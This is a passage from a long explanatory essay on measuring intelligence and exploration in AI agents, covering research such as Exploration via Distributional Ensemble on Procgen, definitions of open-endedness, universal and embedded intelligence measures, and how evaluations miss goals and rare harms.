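The paper's case against passive data collection is stronger. Suppose the assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, its developers retrain it on the pages it has visited, and it gets better at using Amazon. Eventually it never looks anywhere else, even if other shops are cheaper. Its settings θ* have reached a fixed point, at which they are the best possible settings for the data they produce:

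θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on data generated by a system with settings θ*

Retraining cannot correct the assistant's behavior, because its data contain no mistakes about Amazon and no information about the alternatives. The agent that never pulled the switch was stuck for the same reason.

### A score for choosing the next task

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* proposes choosing the task m with the highest value of

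C(m, π) + α_D · Σ Δ_D(m, mᵢ) − Σ αₖ · Δ_G(m, mₖ)

C is the learning potential, or how much the current policy π could gain from training on m. The second term rewards distance from tasks mᵢ that the search has already found, and the third penalises distance from seed tasks mₖ that people consider useful. The weights α_D and αₖ are positive.

In the following example, the seed task is "book a train ticket" and the search has already found "book a flight". The weight on distance from the seed task is α, and α_D is 0.5.

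| Candidate task | Learning potential | Distance from found task | Distance from seed task | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight on another site | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Compare insurance policies | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Decode an invented alphabet | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.15 | −1.85 |

With no penalty (α = 0, which the formula excludes), the search picks the invented alphabet, which teaches the assistant a lot but helps no user. At α = 3 it picks another flight booking, from which the assistant learns little. Only a weight between 0.5 and 2 selects the insurance task. According to the paper, a strong preference for familiar tasks can hide useful ones. The paper does not specify how to set the weights or calculate learning potential, although it suggests several possible measures of learning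 potential, including information gain and the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. Any such measure has to exclude pure noise, or the search will get stuck on it, as in the noisy-TV problem.

### Practice levels and unseen levels

A more modest form of the argument is easier to test. If exploration makes agents more general, an agent that explores its training levels more should do better in levels it has never seen.

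Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, began with a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always started in one corner, with the goal four steps away along the edge. In the test, it started in another corner, eight steps from the goal. The reward was 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other step, so the best possible totals were 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test. An agent that failed to reach the goal within the 250-step limit would total −10.

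The experiment compared two versions of Q-learning over 100 runs each. One sometimes took random actions, and the other added a bonus for actions it had rarely tried in the current state. Both soon found the best route in training, but in the test only the agent with the bonus found it reliably. The random explorer did much worse, and its results varied widely. The agents stored a separate value for each state-action pair, so the difference cannot come from a neural network recognising similarities between states.

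For more complex games, Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). Several predictors share one network, and each estimates the whole range of returns that an action might bring. EDE treats disagreement between the predictors as ignorance, which more experience can reduce, and the spread of returns on which they agree as chance. The agent then takes the action with the highest

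estimated value + φ × (disagreement between predictors)

where φ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose two predictors agree that action X brings 0 or 10 with equal probability. For action Y, one predicts a certain 4 and the other a certain 6. Both actions have an estimated value of 5, but the variance due to chance is 25 for X and 0 for Y, while the variance due to disagreement is 0 for X and 1 for Y. A bonus for total uncertainty would favour X, from which there is nothing left to learn. EDE favours Y. It also runs several copies of the agent with different values of φ, so some keep exploring throughout training.

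The main benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Each agent trained for 25 million steps, with five runs per game. With each game's scores rescaled to a common range, EDE's median in unseen levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method of the same type. Its average was close to that of IDAAC, the strongest method at the time, although IDAAC's developers had tuned it for each game. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on Bigfish. The table includes PPO, a standard algorithm, and gives average scores in training levels, then in unseen levels.

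| Game | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2, 3.7 | 21.8, 18.5 | 27.5, 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3, 1.6 | 4.9, 3.2 | 15.9, 13.3 |
| Jumper | 8.3, 5.9 | 8.7, 6.3 | 9.0, 5.7 |
| Heist | 7.1, 2.5 | 4.5, 3.5 | 7.2, 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7, 8.4 | 11.5, 9.5 | 1.1, 0.7 |

EDE beat IDAAC on unseen levels in only five of the 16 games. In Bigfish and Dodgeball it also did better on the training levels, so part of its advantage may come from learning those levels better. In Heist, however, EDE did well on the training levels but had the lowest score of the eight methods on unseen levels. Jiang and colleagues list Heist and Miner among four games that need long-range planning, which methods like EDE handle badly.

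EDE also improved performance in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Replacing only the exploration method in an existing agent, Rainbow, raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%, compared with 12.1% for the best specialised agent. Crafter has no separate set of test worlds, so this result shows that exploration helps an agent learn across many worlds, but not that it helps in held-out worlds.

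### What an agent gains from levels it has already solved

Once an agent knows the best route through a level, more exploration cannot raise its score there. But in a new level it may start somewhere else or make a mistake, and then it needs to act well in places the best route avoids. In the small grid, the agent with the bonus had already visited the cells between the new starting corner and the goal.

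*Explore-Go* (2024) points out that this explanation applies mainly to states the agent could have reached in training. It does not explain better results in levels where every state is new.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for those levels in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. In their example, an agent has to move to the centre of a cross from one of its four ends. Each of the four training levels has its own starting point and background colour. An agent that sees only the best routes can learn "on red, go down; on blue, go left" and make no mistakes in training, but this rule is useless on a white background. If the agent also visits the other ends of the cross in every level, it sees each position against each colour, which gives 16 combinations instead of four. Colour then no longer predicts the right move, so the agent has to use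 its position. In their experiment, standard PPO solved all four training levels but failed on a new colour, while an agent trained from all the positions coped with it.

Exploration can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state partly from their estimate for the next state. If an agent enters a side room and leaves without trying the good exit, it underestimates the room's value, and the error spreads to its estimates for the states that lead there. Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to an agent's training data in Four Rooms, a small grid world. The agent then did slightly better in new layouts, but its value estimates became less accurate.

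Their remedy starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to reach the goal from wherever it has ended up, and learns only from this second part. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others, with 20 runs per method. In the new layouts, the remedy outperformed an alternative that gives copies of the agent different exploration bonuses, although the copies explored more of the training layouts. The alternative uses only one component of EDE, so this result does not show that the remedy beats the full method. Most of the tasks involved reaching a place, and the benefit may be smaller in other kinds of task.

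In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, some with random disturbances. In several cases, agents trained without the disturbances did better in the disturbed game than agents trained in it. The agents trained without disturbances did as well or better when both groups had explored similar combinations of state and action, and worse when they had not. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that what an agent has tried matters more than whether it trained under test conditions.

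### Novel and learnable at once

All these agents explored fixed sets of levels. Hughes and colleagues define what it would mean for a system to go on producing new things without end. An observer watches the system's outputs, which could be texts, designs or successive versions of a game-playing program, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected loss in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

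- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for every T and any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

So an observer who stops learning finds later outputs increasingly surprising, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given output. The table applies the definition to four simple systems, with log loss in bits. The observer knows the rule behind each system, but doesn't know the digits of the secret string or how often the first system will print A rather than B. The observer estimates that frequency by adding one imaginary A and one imaginary B to the record of outputs.

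| Output at step T | ℓ(2, 10) | ℓ(2, 20) | ℓ(5, 10) | Novel | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A, every time | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 | No | Yes |
| One flip of a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| T new flips of a fair coin | 10 | 20 | 10 | Yes | No |
| The first T digits of a secret random string of 0s and 1s | 8 | 18 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Repetition is learnable but not novel. Steady noise isn't novel either, because its later values are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. Noise that grows with every step is novel, but an observer can't learn to predict it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a noisy TV, which offers nothing new once the observer has learned its statistics. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary channels, the novelty returns, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

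The last row shows a weakness in the definition. A machine that reveals one more random digit at each step counts as open-ended, though most people would find it dull. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing what the loss measures. A person could choose a loss that ignores the digits, but then the choice of observer, rather than the definition's two conditions, excludes the machine.

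Open-endedness also differs from generality. AlphaGo plays only Go, yet Hughes and colleagues count its successive versions as open-ended for human players, who improve by studying its games but still lose to later versions. They argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is general but not open-ended, because an observer who could model the dataset would eventually run out of things to learn. A person with limited memory might not notice this limit for a very long time.

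"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that a system must be able to discover things to outperform every human across a wide range of tasks. But a system could make its discoveries during training, stop learning, and still outperform everyone at those tasks. The argument is therefore more convincing about how to build such a system than about whether it must keep making discoveries afterwards.

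### Language models in unfamiliar and generated worlds

Language models learn from very broad data, but an agent built on one still has to explore unfamiliar settings. On AutumnBench, the 2025 models tested explored less thoroughly than people. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that exploration has improved since then. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because an agent can finish a game quickly without learning most of its rules.

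Training agents in many generated environments may improve their exploration. Hughes and colleagues describe two systems that predate current language-model agents. POET paired agents with terrains that changed during training, and sometimes moved an agent from one terrain to another. Some agents learned to solve terrains that direct training could not teach them, but POET produced a group of specialists. AdA was a single agent trained in a 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its training prioritized those it could learn most from. It gradually learned to handle more environments it had not trained in, some immediately and others after a few attempts. Larger agents and more tasks extended this range, but new abilities became rarer after about a month of training.

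*Qwen-AgentWorld* applies the idea to language models. It trains a model on more than 10 million records of real interactions to predict how websites, terminals, phones and other digital environments respond, then lets agents practise in about 4,000 environments that the model simulates. It reports that agents can gain more from simulated practice than from training in real environments alone. One advantage is that developers can control the simulator. For example, they can make it return only part of an answer, so that an agent fails if it stops at the first result. This puts direct pressure on the agent to keep looking.

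The developers reported this result themselves, and it measures success at tasks. The agents may have become better at using tools without exploring more. They may also have learned the simulator's mistakes. In the terms of *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, a simulator built from fixed records is a fixed source of data unless somebody keeps updating it, even if it can produce situations that are not in those records. A more direct test of exploration would count how many rules of an unfamiliar world the agents trigger, as AutumnBench does, and compare the counts before and after the simulated practice.

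## Where the measures disagree and what they leave out

Counting the rules an agent triggers would show how thoroughly it explores, but not whether it can use what it finds. All four families of measures have similar gaps, which are easiest to see when the same agents take every test.

### Five agents and four verdicts

Suppose a test consists of ten environments. The shortest program for the first is one bit long, for the second two bits, and so on up to ten, and each environment is one unit harder than the one before. (Complexity and difficulty need not go together, and both depend on the evaluator's choices, but linking them keeps the arithmetic simple.) Five agents take the test:

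- The trivial-task agent solves the two easiest environments perfectly and gets nothing in the other eight.
- The stored-answer agent looks up every action in a table that its designers wrote for this test.
- The bad planner knows exactly what every action does, but chooses so poorly that it gets only a fifth of the available reward in each environment.
- The restless explorer learns well but never stops trying things out, so it gets half of the available reward in each environment.
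- The slow solver learns from very few observations and solves everything, but takes longer than the age of the universe to choose an action.

The table treats the share of reward as the success rate. The best possible Υ is 0.999.

| Agent | Average success Υ | Generality Γ | Capability Ψ | Learning efficiency | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial-task agent | 0.75 | infinite | 2 | Low, with no credit for eight tasks | Probably poor, since easy tasks require little knowledge |
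| Stored-answer agent | 0.999 | infinite | 10 | 0, because its designers supplied every solution | Perfect if the test asks only for predictions in the table |
| Bad planner | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0, because it never reaches the required skill | Perfect |
| Restless explorer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5 | High if the program it produces stops exploring, otherwise 0 | Approaches perfection |
| Slow solver | 0.999 | infinite | 10 | High, because computing time is free | Nearly perfect |

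The trivial-task agent scores higher than the restless explorer on Υ because the two simplest environments have three quarters of the weight. With equal weights, it would score 0.2, less than the explorer. Its Γ is infinite, which reflects the intuition that a general agent can solve every task up to its own level of difficulty. Readers who find this result absurd probably also expect a general agent to solve difficult tasks, which is measured by capability.

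Γ is also slightly higher for the bad planner than for the restless explorer, although the explorer does better in every environment. Both have flat curves, and the spread of a flat curve is greatest when the agent succeeds half the time. The normalised version, γ, is 0 for both.

The stored-answer agent and the slow solver could choose the same action in every situation on the test. Υ and Γ depend only on behaviour, so they would give both agents the same score. Learning efficiency separates them, which matches the intuition that looking up an answer is not intelligent. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, similarly argues that even a lookup table predicts accurately with enough examples, so what counts is how efficiently a system learns. The intuition is strongest when the agent may later face something outside the test. If the table covered everything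 a user would need, they would have little reason to care where the answers came from.

The bad planner has a perfect model and the worst Υ of the five, so whether it counts as general depends on whether generality means knowing the environment or acting well in it. Judging the restless explorer similarly depends on what exploration is for. It wastes half of its opportunities, but its records would be very useful to another agent that had to plan for a reward announced later. ARC-AGI-3 would penalise it for every extra action, while Chollet's formula has no penalty for uninformative actions. In an environment with traps, the explorer might get stuck before it had learned a good model.

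Only the slow solver does well on all four measures, and nobody could ever use it.

### Computing time and memory

The slow solver does so well on Υ because the definition in *Universal Intelligence* places no limits on an agent's internal workings. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) object that a real agent designed to maximise this measure would compute forever and never act.

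The stored-answer agent has the same problem with memory. If each observation is one bit, a table that covers 300 steps needs about 2³⁰⁰ entries (2 × 10⁹⁰), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes two ways to account for an agent's computing time. An evaluator can adjust the agent's performance for the resources it used, or give it a fixed budget and measure the reward it earns within that budget. The paper rejects the adjustment because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it. For example, if the score is reward per second, an agent that guesses in a thousandth of a second and earns 0.1 scores 100, while one that thinks for a second and earns 1 scores 1.

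In Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which Orseau and Ring build on, the evaluator fixes a machine and gives the agent's program a time budget for each step, say a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action and the program keeps computing during the next step. The best agent is the program with the highest average utility on that machine over a weighted set of environments. The slow solver would only ever take the default action.

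Capability rankings depend on the time budget. Suppose one program needs 10ʰ seconds to solve a task of difficulty h, while a second solves every task up to difficulty 4 in one second and nothing harder. With a budget of 1,000 seconds, the second program ranks higher, with a capability of 4 compared to 3. With a million seconds, the first ranks higher, with 6 compared to 4. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* accordingly treats measured intelligence as a property of an algorithm and its hardware together, so a faster chip can raise the score of an unchanged program.

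### An agent that its environment runs

Orseau and Ring avoid choosing a time limit by making the agent part of its environment. They do this in two stages.

A space-embedded agent keeps its program and memory in the environment, which can change or erase them, while a separate, infinitely fast device does its computing. Storing the program in the environment is enough to rule out an agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment. For any program, some environment can detect it and give it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other program a reward of 1. Inq, the strongly asymptotically optimal agent, avoids this problem only because the environments in its proof respond to its actions and have no access to its code.

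A space-time-embedded agent has no separate device. The environment runs its program too, in the way that physics runs a brain. The value of what has happened so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, and each later πₜ is whatever the environment has turned it into by step t. The sum runs over the possible forms of πₜ, and ρ is the probability of each. The utility u scores the sequence so far, and γₜ weights step t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value within a given length limit. The formula needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets done.

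Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid like the Game of Life's, in which each cell switches on or off according to its neighbours. The agent is a patch of cells, and part of the patch is its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. If a glider arrives in 40 steps, a program that needs 500 steps to find the perfect evasive move protects the heart no better than one that does nothing.

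This corrects the assessment of the slow solver, but it does not measure breadth. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells stays unchanged until something hits it. If the heart is such a block and a glider has only a 1% chance of ever hitting it, an agent that does nothing has a 99% chance of keeping its heart indefinitely. To reward breadth, an evaluator would have to include many things to achieve in u or many kinds of world in ρ.

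Orseau and Ring admit that they know far too little about ρ, which describes the universe for a real agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think the framework captures all the problems of being part of the world, but doubt that its assumptions are enough to make it a useful theory of intelligence.

### Where the agent ends

Once the cells interact, the agent's patch mixes with its surroundings and may drift away from where it began. Orseau and Ring note that πₜ then does little more than mark the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, and they leave open where the agent ends.

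Bennett thinks ordinary measures go wrong because they score software as if it were separate from the machine that runs it. He writes the outcome as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it succeeds or fails. Changing f₂ can change the outcome while f₁ stays the same. He calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who believed that an immaterial mind moved the body.

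In the corridor, a program that sends the same signal at every step earns 0.06 per step if the signal is wired to L and 0.20 if it is wired to R, so its score depends on the wiring as well as on the program.

An engineer could answer that she compares programs while keeping the wiring and the corridor fixed. That comparison is fair, and Bennett's objection does not apply to it, but the objection does count against any claim that a program has a certain level of intelligence regardless of the machine it runs on.

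Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even whether something counts as an agent depends on a frame of reference. They list four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to its inputs. The observer must choose how to apply each condition. The boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick. The boundary of a neural network can go around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two. The stored-answer agent adapts at every step if any response to an observation counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change in its table counts.

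Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame to later work. Their conclusion is compatible with measuring agents if the evaluator states the boundary, as ARC Prize does when it names the harness used to produce a score.

Bennett's own remedy is to score the body, software and surroundings as one system. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other does and some more. This comparison, like the similar one in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, doesn't rank systems that specialize in different tasks. A designer also can't use it to tell whether the software or the body made a system more adaptable, unless she goes back to changing one of them at a time.

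### Environments that predict the agent

The environments in the formula for Υ react only to what an agent does, whereas people often react to what they think someone would do. For example, an employer may hire only applicants who would leave cash on a desk untouched, judging this from their references rather than by testing them.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, add extended environments to the sum. An extended environment can run a copy of the agent in another situation and base the reward on what the copy does. The weights are still 2^(−K). Two agents that would always behave identically in ordinary environments can now get different scores, because they may differ in what they would do after a move that neither ever makes.

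In one example, a room contains a button a quarter of the time. If there is a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for ignoring it. If there is no button, the agent gets −1 if it would have pressed one and 1 if it would not. Always pressing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pressing earns 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps. Pressing a button always gave them the higher immediate reward, and nothing they observed indicated that their rewards in empty rooms depended on whether they would have pressed one.

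Prediction becomes harder when the environment contains other learners. The usual guarantee for a Bayesian agent's predictions requires its prior to give some weight to the true environment. If two agents are learning about each other, each therefore needs a list of possible opponents that includes the other. But each agent's behaviour depends on its own list, so adding a missing opponent to one list changes how that agent behaves and may make the other list incomplete.

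*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, looks for lists that are already complete in this sense. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions along with their observations. This is circular, so they all consult the same "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Its answers are sometimes random, which avoids contradictions. The paper proves that the agents' predictions of one another then become accurate.

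Such an agent may treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers the copy's choice independent of its own always expects more from defecting. An agent that instead believes the copy will make the same choice as it does with probability q, whatever it chooses, expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so defecting brings a higher reward whatever the copy does.

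Υ cannot settle this dispute because its environments do not include a game against a copy of whichever agent is taking the test. They can include a game against one particular program, where defecting earns more than cooperating. The extended environments do include the game against a copy, and a program that cooperates there earns 3 while one that defects earns 1.

The theory describes an ideal agent and does not supply a score. Its agents are incomputable and share an oracle, which real agents do not have. An agent's beliefs about itself can also make a dogmatic prior worse. For example, an agent in the corridor could take the fact that it pressed R as evidence that its universe has no rewards.

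Predicting one's own actions can interfere with predicting the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that uses a single universal mixture to predict both its actions and its observations. In their test environment, the reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They show that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident of this rule. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem in every deterministic environment. They do not know whether the fix extends to environments with randomness, or whether the agent would ever choose those sequences of actions.

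### Finding the right concepts

Missing information is a sum over states and actions, so the evaluator needs a list of both. In the corridor, the agent also receives this list, as five cell numbers and two buttons. An agent with only a camera would first have to discover that its position matters.

Suppose the wall behind the corridor has 20 lamps that flicker at random. The five cells can then produce 5 × 2²⁰, or about 5.2 million, different pictures. An agent that treats every picture as a separate state has 10.5 million combinations of picture and action to learn, compared with ten for an agent that ignores the lamps. After a million steps, the first agent has tried fewer than one in ten of its combinations. Most of the difficulty is in learning to sort the pictures into the five cells, and a test that gives the agent the cell numbers removes it.

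The theorem that competent agents must have a model of their environment also assumes that the states are given, and Majumdar requires all tasks in a family to share one set of observations and actions. Υ is a partial exception because its environments provide observations without marking which parts matter, so an agent that learns has to form its own concepts to do well. But the stored-answer agent gets the same score without forming any concepts. ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench test concept formation to some extent by hiding the rules of their worlds, although they still supply a tidy grid and a list of actions.

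Bennett's 2023 paper comes closest to solving this problem, because it counts the choice of concepts towards intelligence. He calls the set of facts that a system can express its vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes "the agent is in cell 2", the single rule "in cell 2, press L" covers about a million pictures. A system that could express only whole pictures would need a separate rule for each. Bennett extends his preference for weak rules, those that rule out the least, to vocabularies, which he rates by how weak their correct rules can be. He proves that the most intelligent combination of vocabulary and rule maximises both the vocabulary's rating and the rule's weakness.

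Beyond a certain point, enlarging the vocabulary can raise the rating without producing a better rule, a flaw he partly acknowledges. The rating is highest for a vocabulary that contains every possible fact, which no finite system could hold, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable. Having every concept available also doesn't show that a system can pick out the useful one, which is the ability in question.

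To test whether an agent has learned a particular concept, an evaluator could change everything else. If the agent learns while the lamps flicker and still acts well after the evaluator replaces them with a painting, it has probably learned to attend to its position. This test works only for concepts the evaluator has already thought of.

### Aims and harm

The environment supplies the goal as a reward in the formula for Υ, and the examiner names it in the definition based on failure rates. A high score therefore shows that an agent can pursue many goals, but not which ones it will pursue when nobody sets them. An agent that can reach any cell of the corridor on request might go to either end, or nowhere, if left alone. Bennett (2025) notes that Legg and Hutter implicitly separate intelligence from goals, which fits the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence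 can go with almost any goal. Bennett rejects this separation because he thinks a system's body already implies goals. Even if he is right, counting completed tasks would not reveal those goals.

The measures also do not count any harm that does not reduce the agent's score. Suppose two agents have to find out which of 20 jars are fragile. One reads the labels and the other drops every jar. Both end up with no missing information, and both have the same value if the reward depends only on correct answers.

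In Majumdar's framework, performance can include a penalty for breaking a constraint, or the evaluator can report separately how often the agent breaks one. If breaking a constraint adds 0.6 to the agent's score and the penalty is 0.5, the score still goes up. A separate limit on how often the agent breaks constraints avoids this problem, but Majumdar's indicator is either 0 or 1 for each task, so breaking a jar counts as much as starting a fire.

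Ruling out rare harms also takes many tests. If an agent completes 300 randomly drawn tasks without a violation, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a violation. These results apply only to violations that the evaluator defined in advance, on tasks like those in the test. An exploring agent may try things that nobody had thought to forbid.
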